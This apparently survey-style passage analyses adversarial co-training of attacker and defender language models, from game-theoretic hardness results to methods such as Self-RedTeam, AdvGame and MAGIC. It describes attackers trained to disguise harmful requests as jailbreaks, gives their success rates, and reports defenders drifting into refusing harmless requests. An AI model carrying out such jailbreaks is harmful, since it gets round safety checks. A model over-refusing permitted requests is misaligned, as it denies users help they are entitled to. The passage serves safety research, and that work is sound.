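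- *CLS*, short for continuous local search, contains the problems that are in both PLS and PPAD. They include finding a point where gradient descent comes to rest.

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any problem that is complete for PLS, PPAD or CLS, and most theorists doubt that one exists.

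Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2023 that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium in an adversarial team game is CLS-complete. In an *ε-approximate* equilibrium, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching. The same paper gives a method that finds one in a number of rounds proportional to a polynomial in the size of the game, divided by $\varepsilon^4$. Each round has four steps:

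1. Compute the attacker's best response to the defenders' current strategies.
2. Move each defender by one small gradient step against that attack.
3. Use a linear program to find the mixture of attacks that would make the defenders' new strategies as close as possible to an equilibrium.
4. Stop if no player can now gain more than $\varepsilon$.

The proof uses a smoothed version of the attacker's best possible payoff, which falls by at least an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^4$ each round until the method ends. It can't fall forever, so the method must end. The attacker needs the mixture in step 3 because its best response is often a single attack, which the defenders would immediately learn to block.

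The method and the hardness result don't conflict, because they concern different levels of precision. Making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller multiplies the bound on the number of rounds by 10,000, which may be acceptable for one more digit of accuracy but not for many. *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (2024) explains that CLS-hardness is evidence against the existence of a method whose running time is polynomial in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, roughly the number of digits. So a rough equilibrium can be computed, at least when someone can write the game down and compute exact best responses.

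A rough equilibrium may still be a bad one. If the method started with both assistants always checking notices, it would stop immediately and leave attack success at 100%.

The problem remains hard even with few defenders. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is CLS-complete even for two defenders and one attacker. In the proof, the attacker forces the two defenders to play alike, which turns the game into another problem already known to be hard. The paper also describes a game of this size whose only equilibrium involves irrational probabilities, so it can't be written exactly as fractions.

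The problem is harder still with teams on both sides. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proves that the case of two attackers against two defenders is already PPAD-complete, even for much rougher approximations.

| Attackers | Defenders | Difficulty of finding an approximate equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | In P |
| One | Several, each in its own zero-sum game | In P |
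| One | Two or more with a shared payoff | CLS-complete |
| Two or more with a shared payoff | Two or more with a shared payoff | PPAD-complete |

The standard learning methods can fail completely in the last of these cases. *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games* (Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2023) presents a game between two teams of two, in which every player picks heads or tails. If teammates agree on both teams, the game is matching pennies, where one team wins if the two teams' choices match and the other wins if they differ. If teammates agree on only one team, the other team forfeits a penalty to it. The only equilibrium is for all four players to choose at random.

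With small enough steps, simultaneous gradient steps, optimistic steps and two related methods all fail to converge from almost every starting point. Averaging the strategies isn't a reliable remedy either. In a slightly altered version of the game, the averages converged, but not to an equilibrium. The regret argument fails because each player measures regret only against its own options, and a team may need two members to change strategy at once to improve.

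Kalogiannis and colleagues also propose a fix that keeps a slowly moving estimate of where the players should settle and pulls them towards it. This method converged in the team matching game, but it is guaranteed to converge only if it starts near an equilibrium and the payoffs meet certain conditions.

None of this proves that one attacker and several defenders with a shared payoff will fail to converge, but the positive result for that case relies on a procedure in which the attacker finds its best response before the defenders take each small step. The nearest equivalent for language models would be to train the attacker against frozen defenders until it stops improving, update the defenders slightly, and repeat. That would take a lot of compute, and nobody could be sure that the attacker had found its best response.

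### Learning against past opponents

*Fictitious play*, an older method from game theory, resembles the hall of fame that kept old robots and Core War programs in training. Each player assumes that its opponent will choose at random from the opponent's past moves, and picks the best reply to that mixture. A defender that has seen 60 forged notices and 40 forged requests checks notices, even if the last ten attacks were all requests. As moves accumulate, each new one changes the mixture less, so the average strategies can settle even while the individual moves keep changing.

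*Fictitious play in 'one-against-all' multi-player games* (Sela, 1999) studies one player who has to use the same strategy against $n$ separate opponents. If all $n$ games are zero-sum, as when an attacker sends one attack to several independent defenders, fictitious play approaches the set of equilibria. But it converges slowly even in two-player zero-sum games, and *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games* notes that it can fail to converge when the game is not zero-sum.

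Attacks that take several turns are harder to analyse. Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2023), in *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions*, studied games in which the situation can change after each round of moves. They proved that finding a *stationary* equilibrium, whose strategies depend on the current situation and not on the time, is generally PPAD-hard unless the network is a star. They also proved that a form of fictitious play converges in a star, which is the network formed by one attacker and many defenders. However, with two or more defenders, their definition allows only the attacker's moves to influence the next situation. The theorem therefore doesn't cover real conversations, where the defenders' answers influence it too.

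*Double oracle* methods use the past more selectively. Each side keeps a list of strategies, and a program computes an equilibrium of the smaller game restricted to the listed strategies. Each side then looks for the best reply to its opponent's equilibrium mixture and adds it to its list. When neither side can find a better reply, the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game.

In the game of notices and requests, suppose the attacker's list contains only forged notices and the defender's contains only checking notices. The attacker adds forged requests, which always beat this defender, so the defender adds checking requests. Both lists are now complete, the small game's equilibrium is an equal mixture, and the search ends. The earlier cycle doesn't start again, because each side has to prepare for both of its opponent's options. In any finite game the search must end, because each round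 adds a new strategy, but the lists may become enormous first.

Nobody can list every attack a language model might write or calculate the best one. *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) replace the exact best reply with a model trained by reinforcement learning. Each new attacker or defender trains against a mixture of frozen opponents. Training thus becomes a series of ordinary optimisation problems, and the mixtures are meant to keep the players from cycling through the same strategies.

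### The Gamified Red-teaming Solver

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to language models with a method called the Gamified Red-teaming Solver. Both sides started from the same 3-billion-parameter model, but the researchers first fine-tuned the attacker to attack. The attacker tried to get harmful answers from the defender in three-round conversations. The first message came from a human-written collection, and the attacker wrote the next two.

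Another model scored how harmful each answer was. The attacker's reward was this score plus a bonus for varied attacks, and the defender's reward was the negative of the attacker's. The researchers built up a population of attackers and a population of defenders, computed an equilibrium mixture between the two, and trained each new model against frozen opponents drawn from that mixture.

They measured progress by *exploitability*, the total amount the two sides could gain by switching to their best replies. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium. Over 15 iterations it fell from 6.2 to about 0.8, in the units of the harmfulness score.

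The attack success rate is the share of answers that the scoring model judged harmful. It fell from 52% to 1% on the human-written opening messages. In the later rounds of conversation, where the attacker wrote its own messages, the final populations reached a balance at a rate of about 10%.

Playing models from different iterations against each other showed that both sides had improved. The final attackers raised the success rate against the untrained defender from 40% to 70%, while the final defenders cut the untrained attacker's success rate from 40% to almost zero. The attackers were much stronger at the end, even though they succeeded less often against their current opponents.

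Ma and colleagues also compared these models with ones trained against a single frozen opponent. The table gives the average harmfulness of the answers, where a positive number means harmful and a negative one means safe.

| Attacker | Defender | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Trained against one frozen attacker | −9.65 |
| From the solver | Trained against one frozen attacker | +7.43 |
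| Trained against one frozen defender | Frozen | +10.02 |
| Trained against one frozen defender | From the solver | −6.90 |

Models trained against one opponent did very well against a frozen model but lost badly to models from the solver. This is good evidence for training against a changing population. But it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the population and how much from the equilibrium mixtures. Separating the two would require a comparison with training against opponents drawn equally from the whole population.

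The evidence that the solver reached an equilibrium is weaker. Exploitability depends on each side's best possible reply, but a language-model experiment can use only the replies that training finds. If training misses a strong attack, measured exploitability is too low. A figure of 0.8 therefore means the researchers found little left to exploit, but the true figure could be higher.

Ma and colleagues prove a convergence result, but it depends on conditions that a short training run can't meet. The variety bonus has to fade to zero, the updates have to shrink on a particular schedule, and the players have to approach exact best replies as the number of iterations goes to infinity. The guarantee also applies to a mixture of models, so a company that deployed only the newest defender would lose it.

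The solver also differs from the arrangement with three assistants that all learn at once. In the solver, each side is a single player choosing among its saved models, and only the newest model learns. A company could use the same method for three different assistants by saving versions of each, but Ma and colleagues didn't test this.

### What changes with neural networks

Most of the theorems describe players who assign probabilities to a list of options, so payoffs are linear in each player's strategy. A neural network's behaviour isn't linear in its weights. For example, two checkpoints may both resist an attack that succeeds against a network with their average weights. The regret formula and the linear programs still apply to random choices among whole models, but gradient training adjusts the weights of a single model.

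For games with such irregular payoffs, theorists usually settle for *stationary points*, where neither player can improve by following its gradient. Even these can be hard to find. The 2026 proof about two teams also shows that finding an approximate stationary point is PPAD-complete even when the payoff is a quadratic function of the players' numbers. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) proves a hardness result for problems with just two dimensions. These are worst-case results, so they rule out a general guarantee but don't show that any particular training run will fail. A stationary point also may not be an equilibrium, because a player might still gain from a large change of strategy.

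Language-model training departs from the theory in other ways. The theorems above mostly assume that players have exact gradients or exact best replies, whereas a language-model attacker estimates its gradient from a few attempts. The existence theorems, like Liu and colleagues' safety guarantee, don't show that training reaches an equilibrium. Many rewards aren't zero-sum, and developers often change the tasks, tools or scoring during a run, which changes the game.

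Most of these problems do not affect von Neumann's theorem, restated in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017), that a finite two-player zero-sum game has a single value, $v$. Some mixture of defences holds every attacker to $v$ or less, and some mixture of attacks earns at least $v$ against every defender. The theorem applies even to neural networks if the players can choose at random among whole models, because computers store each weight with limited precision, which makes the number of possible models of a given size finite.

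If the payoff is the attack success rate, an attacker's success against the best defence can therefore never exceed $v$, however long it trains. In the game of notices and requests, $v$ is 50%. An attacker can still go from 40% to 100% against a saved defender that has a weakness, because that defender isn't the best possible one. Nobody knows $v$ for language models, so a developer can't tell from a flat curve whether the attacker has reached the limit or stopped learning before it got there.

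The limit $v$ also depends on which options the attacker and defender have. If developers give the attacker a new tool without removing any of its old options, $v$ rises or stays the same. New options for the defender, such as a way to check where a document came from, lower $v$ or leave it unchanged. An attacker's success rate against the best defence can keep rising over many years only if such changes keep raising $v$, and it can't exceed 100%.

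## What co-training with a single defender settles on

In three of the most detailed experiments with one attacker and one learning defender, the defender learned to stop most or nearly all attempts by the attacker it trained with. Attackers it hadn't trained with still beat it fairly often. Any experiment with several defenders has to improve on that result. In all three experiments, the attacker rewrites a harmful request, such as one for help with hacking, so that the defender answers when it should refuse. None of the three covers prompt injections.

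### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, trains one set of weights as both attacker and defender. Training starts from seed requests, half of them harmful and half harmless. The model first rewrites a seed under the attacker's instructions, either disguising a harmful request or making a harmless one look suspicious. It then answers the rewritten request under the defender's instructions. In each role it reasons before writing, without access to the other role's reasoning. Half of the seeds go straight to the defender, so that it also practises on unaltered requests.

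A judge model then labels whether the request was harmful and whether the answer was harmful or a refusal. The defender earns reward for a safe answer, and more for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one. The attacker gets the negative of this reward, with small adjustments for whether it followed the required format and kept the seed's original intent. Because both roles share the same weights but receive opposite rewards, the program calculates advantages separately for each role, which Liu and colleagues found critical.

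The fairest way to measure what the learning attacker adds is to compare the co-trained defender with one trained by the same method on a fixed set of prompts. The table gives attack success rates, as shares of test prompts, for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters.

| Test prompts | Original model | Trained on fixed prompts | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, disguised harmful requests | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
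| WildGuardTest, disguised harmful requests | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench, attacks from many known methods | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Jailbreak prompts collected online | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

Fixed prompts account for more than half of the reduction in every row and all of it in the last. The learning Self-RedTeam attacker still helps on three of the four tests. Its tactics also stay more varied than those of an attacker trained against a frozen defender, which used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. The Self-RedTeam attacker used no tactic in more than 30% of its attacks.

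Liu and colleagues assume, but don't show, that training converges to the equilibrium described in their safety theorem. The theorem covers only the zero-sum part of the reward. They treat the format and intent rewards as approximate limits on which strategies the players may use, and the theorem holds exactly only if the penalties for crossing those limits are infinite.

The paper cites the defender's rate of harmless answers, which levels off near 100%, as evidence that training heads in the right direction. However, the defender trained on fixed prompts also reached nearly 100%, and got there faster, although it did worse on new attacks. Because the rate levels off near 100% with or without a learning attacker, it is poor evidence that the attacker and defender have reached an equilibrium. The runs also stopped after 200 steps of a 300-step schedule, which had by then cut the size of the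 updates to about a third.

The flat curve does not reflect attacks that spread a request over several messages. After training, such an attacker still succeeded on 66% of test cases against the 14-billion-parameter model, down from 76%, and on 80% against the 7-billion-parameter model, down from 88%. The attacker in the training loop writes only single messages, so the defender had never trained against multi-message attacks.

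### Refusing everything can be an equilibrium

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) raises two objections to Self-RedTeam. The first is that the theorem's equilibria include a defender that refuses every request. A small version of the game shows why. Each cell gives the defender's payoff, which the attacker tries to minimize.

| Defender | Harmful request | Harmless request |
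|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses only harmful requests | 0 | +1 |
| Answers everything | −1 | +1 |

Suppose the attacker sends only harmful requests. A defender that refuses everything gets a payoff of 0. The defender can't raise that payoff by changing its behavior, and the attacker can't lower it, so the two are in equilibrium. A defender that refuses only harmful requests also gets 0 and is also in equilibrium with this attacker. The two defenders differ only on harmless requests, which the attacker has no incentive to send, so nothing in the game would train the first defender to behave like the second.

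This objection is correct about the theorem, but the training setup partly addresses it. Suppose a defender earns 1 for a safe answer and −1 for a harmful one, plus 0.5 for deciding correctly whether to refuse and −0.5 for deciding wrongly. A defender that refuses everything earns 1.5 on harmful requests and 0.5 on harmless ones, which averages 1 if the two are equally common. One that refuses only harmful requests averages 1.5. So the defender has a reason to answer harmless requests, as long as it keeps seeing them. The program guarantees that it does by choosing the seed requests, and the attacker loses reward if it rewrites a harmless request into a harmful one.

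In practice, defenders drift towards refusing everything but don't reach that point. After Self-RedTeam training, Llama-3.1-8B answered 93.6% of harmless requests that look suspicious, down from 98.4%. Without the private reasoning step, it answered 52.8%. Paulus and colleagues trained their own copy with the published code and measured 72.8%, using a different judge. If only attack success were reported, much of this drift would look like progress.

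### When the attacker and defender share weights

The second objection is that a model playing both roles may come to agree with itself. Let $y_A$ be the attack, $y_D$ the answer and $r$ the defender's reward. If $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, each exchange pushes the weights in the direction

$$r\,\bigl(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_D\mid y_A)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_A)\bigr).$$

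Each gradient is the change in the weights that would most quickly make that text more probable. If the defender resists, $r$ is positive, so the update makes the answer more probable and the attack less probable. If the attack works, $r$ is negative and both effects reverse.

When the attacker and defender share weights, every update that trains the defender also changes the attacker. With two separate models, each training signal would update only the model it was meant for. For example, if the defender learns to recognise harmful requests disguised as fiction, the shared model might become reluctant to write such requests as the attacker, even though they would still fool other models. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the two training signals conflict and leave the model mediocre in both roles.

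To a first approximation, a defender update's side effect on the attacker depends on the dot product of their gradients, which can be positive or negative, so the algebra doesn't prove the prediction. La Malfa and colleagues test it indirectly by comparing Self-RedTeam's attackers with attackers that have their own weights.

Their alternative, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the original model and trains two *adapters* (small sets of extra weights), one for each role. The adapters increase the number of parameters by about 1% to 3%. In the main test, each attacker rewrote 100 harmful requests, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the target gave substantial help.

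| Model size and target | Shared-weight attacker | Attacker with its own adapter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, against the original model | 18% | 35% |
| 7 billion parameters, against the original model | 9% | 24% |
| 3 billion parameters, against the other method's defender | 6% | 17% |
| 7 billion parameters, against the other method's defender | 6% | 18% |

The first two rows are the better evidence, since both attackers face the same target. In the last two, a low rate could mean a weak attacker or a strong defender. The gaps are nearly three standard errors wide, so chance is unlikely to explain them. But at 3 billion parameters the shared-weight attacker often gave advice on improving the prompt instead of writing an attack, so part of the gap at that size reflects a failure at the basic task. The two methods also differ in how many weights they train and how fast. Training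 one adapter for both roles would isolate the effect of sharing.

Better attackers didn't reliably produce better defenders. These are the success rates of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests:

| Model size | Original model | Shared weights | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| 7 billion | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| 14 billion | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

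Separation helped the smallest defender a lot and the larger ones not at all on this test. It also didn't guarantee stable training. In one 7-billion-parameter run, the defender complied with 90.4% of ordinary harmless requests at step 50 but only 3.2% at step 100, when the judge counted 98.4% of HarmBench attacks as successful. La Malfa and colleagues report that their adapters sometimes collapse into producing nonsense, typically a long row of exclamation marks.

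The evidence that sharing weights weakens the attacker is fairly good, at least in small models. Whether it weakens the defender seems to depend on model size.

### AdvGame: two models and pairwise comparisons

Paulus and colleagues avoid the problem with AdvGame, a method that trains two full models at once. Its rewards are not zero-sum and come from comparisons. For each seed, the attacker writes two versions of the request and the defender answers each version twice. A judge picks the better answer in each pair. It then compares the two attacks using the better answer to each, so the attacker effectively trains against a slightly improved defender. Paulus and colleagues prefer comparisons because language models judge which of two answers is better more reliably than they assign scores.

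On paper, this game has exactly one equilibrium, which removes the ambiguity between useful and useless defenders. The reason is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $R$ is the defender's reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the defender's best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. Suppose that model gives an unsafe answer 80% of the time and a safe one 20% of the time, and the safe answer's reward is higher by 1. With $\beta=0.1$, the value in the experiments, the best policy still gives the unsafe answer about 0.02% of the time. Even a perfect equilibrium in this game is therefore not perfectly safe. Nor does the result show that training finds the equilibrium.

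One experiment tests how much the learning attacker matters. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B after training with the full method and with variants that each change one part.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Prompts collected online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns the format but not how to win | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
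| Latest weights write the training text | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training the attacker halves the attack success rate on WildJailbreak and barely changes it on HarmBench. The other two choices matter more. In the full method, a copy of each model that uses a moving average of its recent weights generates the attacks or answers, and these averaged copies are also the final models.

Paulus and colleagues report smooth, stable reward curves for the full method. A variant that uses scores and the group-based advantages described at the start had large swings, and its defender's reward on validation prompts declined. With a judge that scored answers separately, both players' validation curves looked better than in the full method, but the defender was much less safe in the final tests. The two methods' curves came from different judges, so their heights weren't comparable.

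AdvGame's final attacker is more effective against other models than against the defender it trained with. Given ten attempts per request, it succeeded on 55.6% of HarmBench requests against the original Qwen model, 40.9% against Self-RedTeam's defender and 11.3% against its own. AdvGame's defender is more vulnerable to a method that uses the model's gradients to find effective strings of characters. That method succeeded 25.3% of the time against AdvGame's defender and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam's. AdvGame's attacker writes only readable text, so its defender never trained on such strings.

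The drift towards refusal also returned. The share of suspicious-looking harmless requests that the defender answered fell from 100% to 94.4% for Qwen and from 98.8% to 69.9% for Llama. Paulus and colleagues blame the larger drop on the weaker Llama attacker, which covered too few kinds of disguised harmless request. In the variant with scores, HarmBench attacks on the Llama defender succeeded only 1.7% of the time. A company that looked only at that figure would choose this model, but it answered only 45.6% of the suspicious-looking harmless requests.

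### MAGIC: two models taking turns

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses separate models but freezes one while the other learns, switching every 15 steps. The attacker is first trained on examples of 20 ways to rewrite a request, with the reasoning behind them, because an ordinary safety-trained model tends to refuse to write attacks.

Wen and colleagues model training as a game in which the attacker moves first. They aim for a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which the defender gives a best answer to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. An ordinary Nash equilibrium allows worse answers to unused prompts. Suppose the attacker's usual prompts give the defender 0, and the defender would answer some unused prompt helpfully nine times in ten, for +1, and unsafely the tenth time, for −1. The defender would average +0.8, so the attacker has no reason to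 switch to that prompt. Subgame perfection rules this out, because the defender would score higher by always answering helpfully. It also rules out the defender that refuses everything in the small game above. However, training can't enforce this stricter condition, because a defender learns only from the prompts it sees.

In MAGIC's own tests, its defender did much better than Self-RedTeam's. All figures are success rates for HarmBench's ready-made attacks on Qwen2.5-7B. The papers use different judges and test settings, which changes the original model's score, so only figures in the same row can be compared fairly.

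| Tested by | Original model | Self-RedTeam | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 27.8% | 16.1% | Same as previous column |
| La Malfa and colleagues | 23.4% | 15.6% | 15.6% (separate adapters) |
| Paulus and colleagues | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% (AdvGame) |
| Wen and colleagues | 36.3% | 23.7% | 5.5% (MAGIC) |

The last row probably overstates MAGIC's performance, because the judge that scored it also supplied MAGIC's training rewards. With GPT-4o as the judge, the success rate of plain HarmBench requests fell from 25.6% to 13.4%. The strongest of five automated attack methods still succeeded 54.7% of the time, down from 75.0%.

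MAGIC also gives the clearest account of a contest levelling off. Wen and colleagues played attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 320 harmful requests. The attacker improved early on, the defender adapted quickly, and further gains for the attacker then became harder and harder. Wen and colleagues describe the result as an equilibrium. A separate test suggests a different reading. It gave the trained attacker and an untrained one a single attempt at each of 600 requests, against five targets.

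| Target | Untrained attacker | MAGIC's attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0% | 35.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.8% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.7% | 31.3% |
| MAGIC's own defender | 10.5% | 9.0% |

Training made the attacker better against every model except the one it trained against. Against that model, it did no better than an untrained attacker, and the small gap in the last row is within the noise. The attacker had learned something, but its opponent had learned to resist it. Calling this an equilibrium would require evidence that the attacker couldn't find a better attack. Training a fresh attacker against the frozen final defender, as in the robot experiments, would be a good test. The automated methods that still succeeded against this defender had more attempts and could react to its replies, so their success doesn't show whether this is an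 equilibrium.

The attack success rate is also a misleading measure of the learning attacker's effect on the defender. Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with no attacker, with a frozen attacker and with a learning one.

| Training | Disguised harmful requests that succeed | Disguised harmless requests answered | Ordinary harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
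| No attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Learning attacker | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

Of the three trained defenders, the one trained against the learning attacker was the most vulnerable to attacks, but it became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Training against AdvGame's attacker did lower attack success. In both cases the gain over a frozen attacker is real but moderate, and a study that reported only one of the two kinds of error could miss it.

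All of these methods rely on a judge whose weights stay fixed. La Malfa and colleagues describe TriPlay-RL as adding an evaluator as a third trained role to stabilise training. A learning evaluator could correct mistakes that the players have begun to exploit. It also changes the rewards during the run, so a flat reward curve would be even weaker evidence that the attacker and defender had stopped improving.

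### What more defenders could change

Training against more defenders could help an attacker that rarely succeeds. If MAGIC's attacker faced the five targets in the transfer test equally often, its average success rate would start at about 40% instead of 9%. If it trained in groups of four independent attempts and was rewarded only for success, about 71% of the groups would contain both successes and failures, compared with 31% against its own defender alone. The attacker would have more to learn from, although attacks that beat Mistral may not work against the strongest defender.

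The interference from shared weights is a different problem. Extra defenders would help only if their weights were separate from the attacker's, and a single defender with its own weights already provides that separation.

Refusing everything would remain an equilibrium of the idealised game with any number of defenders. If all of them refuse and the attacker sends only harmful requests, each defender gets 0 and none can gain by changing its behaviour. The remedy is to keep sending harmless requests and reward the defenders for answering them. Extra defenders also can't correct a judge that all of them share, since each one can learn the same loophole. Nor can they make the attacker produce attacks it has no means of writing, such as unreadable strings or a conversation over several messages, so developers have to give the attacker those abilities.

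## What happens when defenders share training signals

Adding defenders gives an attacker something new to learn only if they react differently to its attacks. That depends partly on what they share during training. The company with three assistants could let them share:

- *starting weights*, by making all three from copies of one model
- *training attacks*, by adding every attack that fools one assistant to the training data of the other two
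- *a judge*, by having one model decide whether each assistant behaved safely
- *a reward*, by giving all three the same score, such as 1 if none of them leaks a file
- *a baseline*, by comparing each assistant's reward with the average for all three when calculating advantages

If the assistants start with identical weights and receive identical updates, their weights stay identical, so the attacker is in effect training against one defender instead of three. The weights of real assistants would diverge, because the assistants do different work and each one samples its own answers.

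Defenders that share training signals may not drift far apart. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built 150 small language models and tested them on thousands of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Some pairs of models came from the same *pretraining run*, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and then saw the same safety examples in a different order. After a correction for sampling noise, the rates at which the two models in a pair answered each jailbreak had a correlation of 0.984, where 1 would mean that the rates rose and fell together exactly.

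### How AdvEvo-MARL trains a team

AdvEvo-MARL, which Pan and colleagues published in October 2025, trains a team of defenders that share a baseline. Each team in the experiments has three members, each with its own weights. All three start from the same size of Qwen2.5, either 3 or 7 billion parameters, so they may begin as near-copies. In a *chain*, each member reads only the message from the one before it. In a *tree*, two members exchange messages and a third writes the final answer. In a *complete* network, every member reads all the messages.

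The attackers first learn from about 4,000 examples of known attack techniques. The examples include reasoning about how to write each attack. The attackers then rewrite attacks while the defenders solve maths problems and try to resist the attacks. Pan and colleagues don't report how many attackers they trained, although the number matters.

The rewards are

$$R_{\text{attacker}}=\gamma f-\alpha s,\qquad R_{\text{defender}}=\alpha s+\beta t+\gamma f.$$

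Here $s$ is 1 for a safe output and −1 for an unsafe one, $t$ is 1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, and $f$ is 0.5 for the required format and −0.1 otherwise. An attacker's reward depends on the team's final output. A defender's reward also depends on its own answer, because a safe final output can hide an unsafe answer from one member.

In the first half of training, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, and then the two values swap. If the swap applies to the attackers too, as the formula implies, the penalty for a failed attack halves midway. The attackers' reward could then rise even if their attacks did not improve.

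### The arithmetic of the group baseline

In the methods described earlier, the baseline is the average of several attempts by the same model. Pan and colleagues instead average over the members of a team in one episode. With $n$ defenders, defender $k$ has the advantage

$$\hat A_k=r_k-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}r_j.$$

With three defenders and safety rewards only, there are four possible outcomes:

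| Defenders that fall for the attack | Returns | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| One | 1, 1, −1 | 2/3, 2/3, −4/3 |
| Two | 1, −1, −1 | 4/3, −2/3, −2/3 |
| All three | −1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0 |

When an attack beats every defender or fails against all of them, the defenders' advantages are all zero, so they learn nothing from it.

This matters less if the defenders sometimes resist. If each one independently has a 10% chance of resisting an attack, all three fail in 72.9% of episodes and learn nothing from them. In another 24.3%, exactly one resists and gets an advantage of 4/3. If no defender affects another's return, the average update over many episodes points in the same direction as it would without a baseline, but is two-thirds as large. The defenders learn nothing from an attack that none of them ever resists, but this is also true when each defender is compared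 only with its own other attempts.

The attacker can stop learning at the same point, since its advantages are also zero when every attempt succeeds. Neither side then improves, and the attack success rate stays at 100%.

A more serious problem is that any reward shared by the whole group cancels, no matter how many episodes the training includes. If each return contains the same team reward $c$, so does the mean, and subtracting the mean removes $c$. Rewarding all three defenders for a safe final output therefore has no effect on their updates.

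The formula can even discourage defenders from helping each other. Suppose the first defender in a chain recognises an attack that would fool the other two, and can warn them. If it warns them, all three get a return of 1, and its advantage is 0. If it resists the attack without warning them, it gets 1, the others get −1 each, and its advantage is 4/3. Pan and colleagues intend the baseline to strengthen cooperation, but in this case the formula gives the first defender a larger advantage for staying silent.

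The attackers have a similar problem. A single attacker's return is also its group's mean, so its advantage is always zero. With several attackers, the reward for success depends on the same final output for all of them, so it cancels and leaves only differences in format. If the equations were implemented exactly as written, attackers would learn nothing about how to win. But Pan and colleagues found that the attacks became more varied late in training, so their program may calculate the baseline differently, for instance by averaging over many episodes.

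### Other terms do not restore the lost signal

The format and task rewards can differ between defenders, so they can produce an update even when all three defenders fail, but that update may reinforce unsafe answers. Suppose all three give unsafe answers and one also breaks the format. With $\gamma=1$ and no task reward, the returns are −0.5, −0.5 and −1.1, and the advantages are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.4. Training then makes the two well-formatted answers more probable because of their format, even though they are unsafe.

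Pan and colleagues also penalise each defender for moving away from a reference model. The penalty keeps training from changing the defender too abruptly, but it contains no information about which attack worked.

Pan and colleagues take their training algorithm from Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025). *REINFORCE++* also subtracts the average advantage over a whole batch from each advantage and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. Pan and colleagues' equations don't include this step. It could turn an advantage of zero into a positive or negative number, but the number would be the same whether all three defenders had failed or all three had resisted.

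Hu and colleagues criticise methods that reward an answer for beating others in its group, even if it is not good in itself. They are discussing several answers from one model to one prompt, but the criticism applies equally well to a team of defenders.

### Runs with and without the shared baseline

Despite these problems, training went better with the group baseline. In Pan and colleagues' plots, task accuracy rose steadily and attack success stayed under control. The attackers' reward fell over time, and the defenders' reward was higher throughout than in the run without the baseline. That run was erratic, and performance declined towards the end. Its defenders also shortened their answers by about 13.3% over the last 50 steps, the only figure Pan and colleagues give for this comparison. They interpret the shorter answers as avoiding risk at the expense of the task.

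The plots don't show that sharing a baseline caused the improvement. Any baseline usually makes learning steadier, and Pan and colleagues didn't test one that compares each defender with its own past results. The attackers share a baseline too, so they may have learned less in that run, which would lower their reward and make the defenders look better.

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, did compare shared and individual baselines, using cooperative teams with no attacker. Their shared baseline is the average over several attempts by the whole team, so a team reward does not cancel. It causes a different problem, because team members are active at different times and the shared average may suit some of them badly. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the team's mean and standard deviation, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are those for the steps that member $k$ took, the average squared size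 of that member's update grows by a factor of roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the team succeeds in 10% of its attempts, but half of one member's steps belong to successful attempts. The factor for that member is then about 4.6. Using a separate mean and standard deviation for each member brings the factor back to 1.

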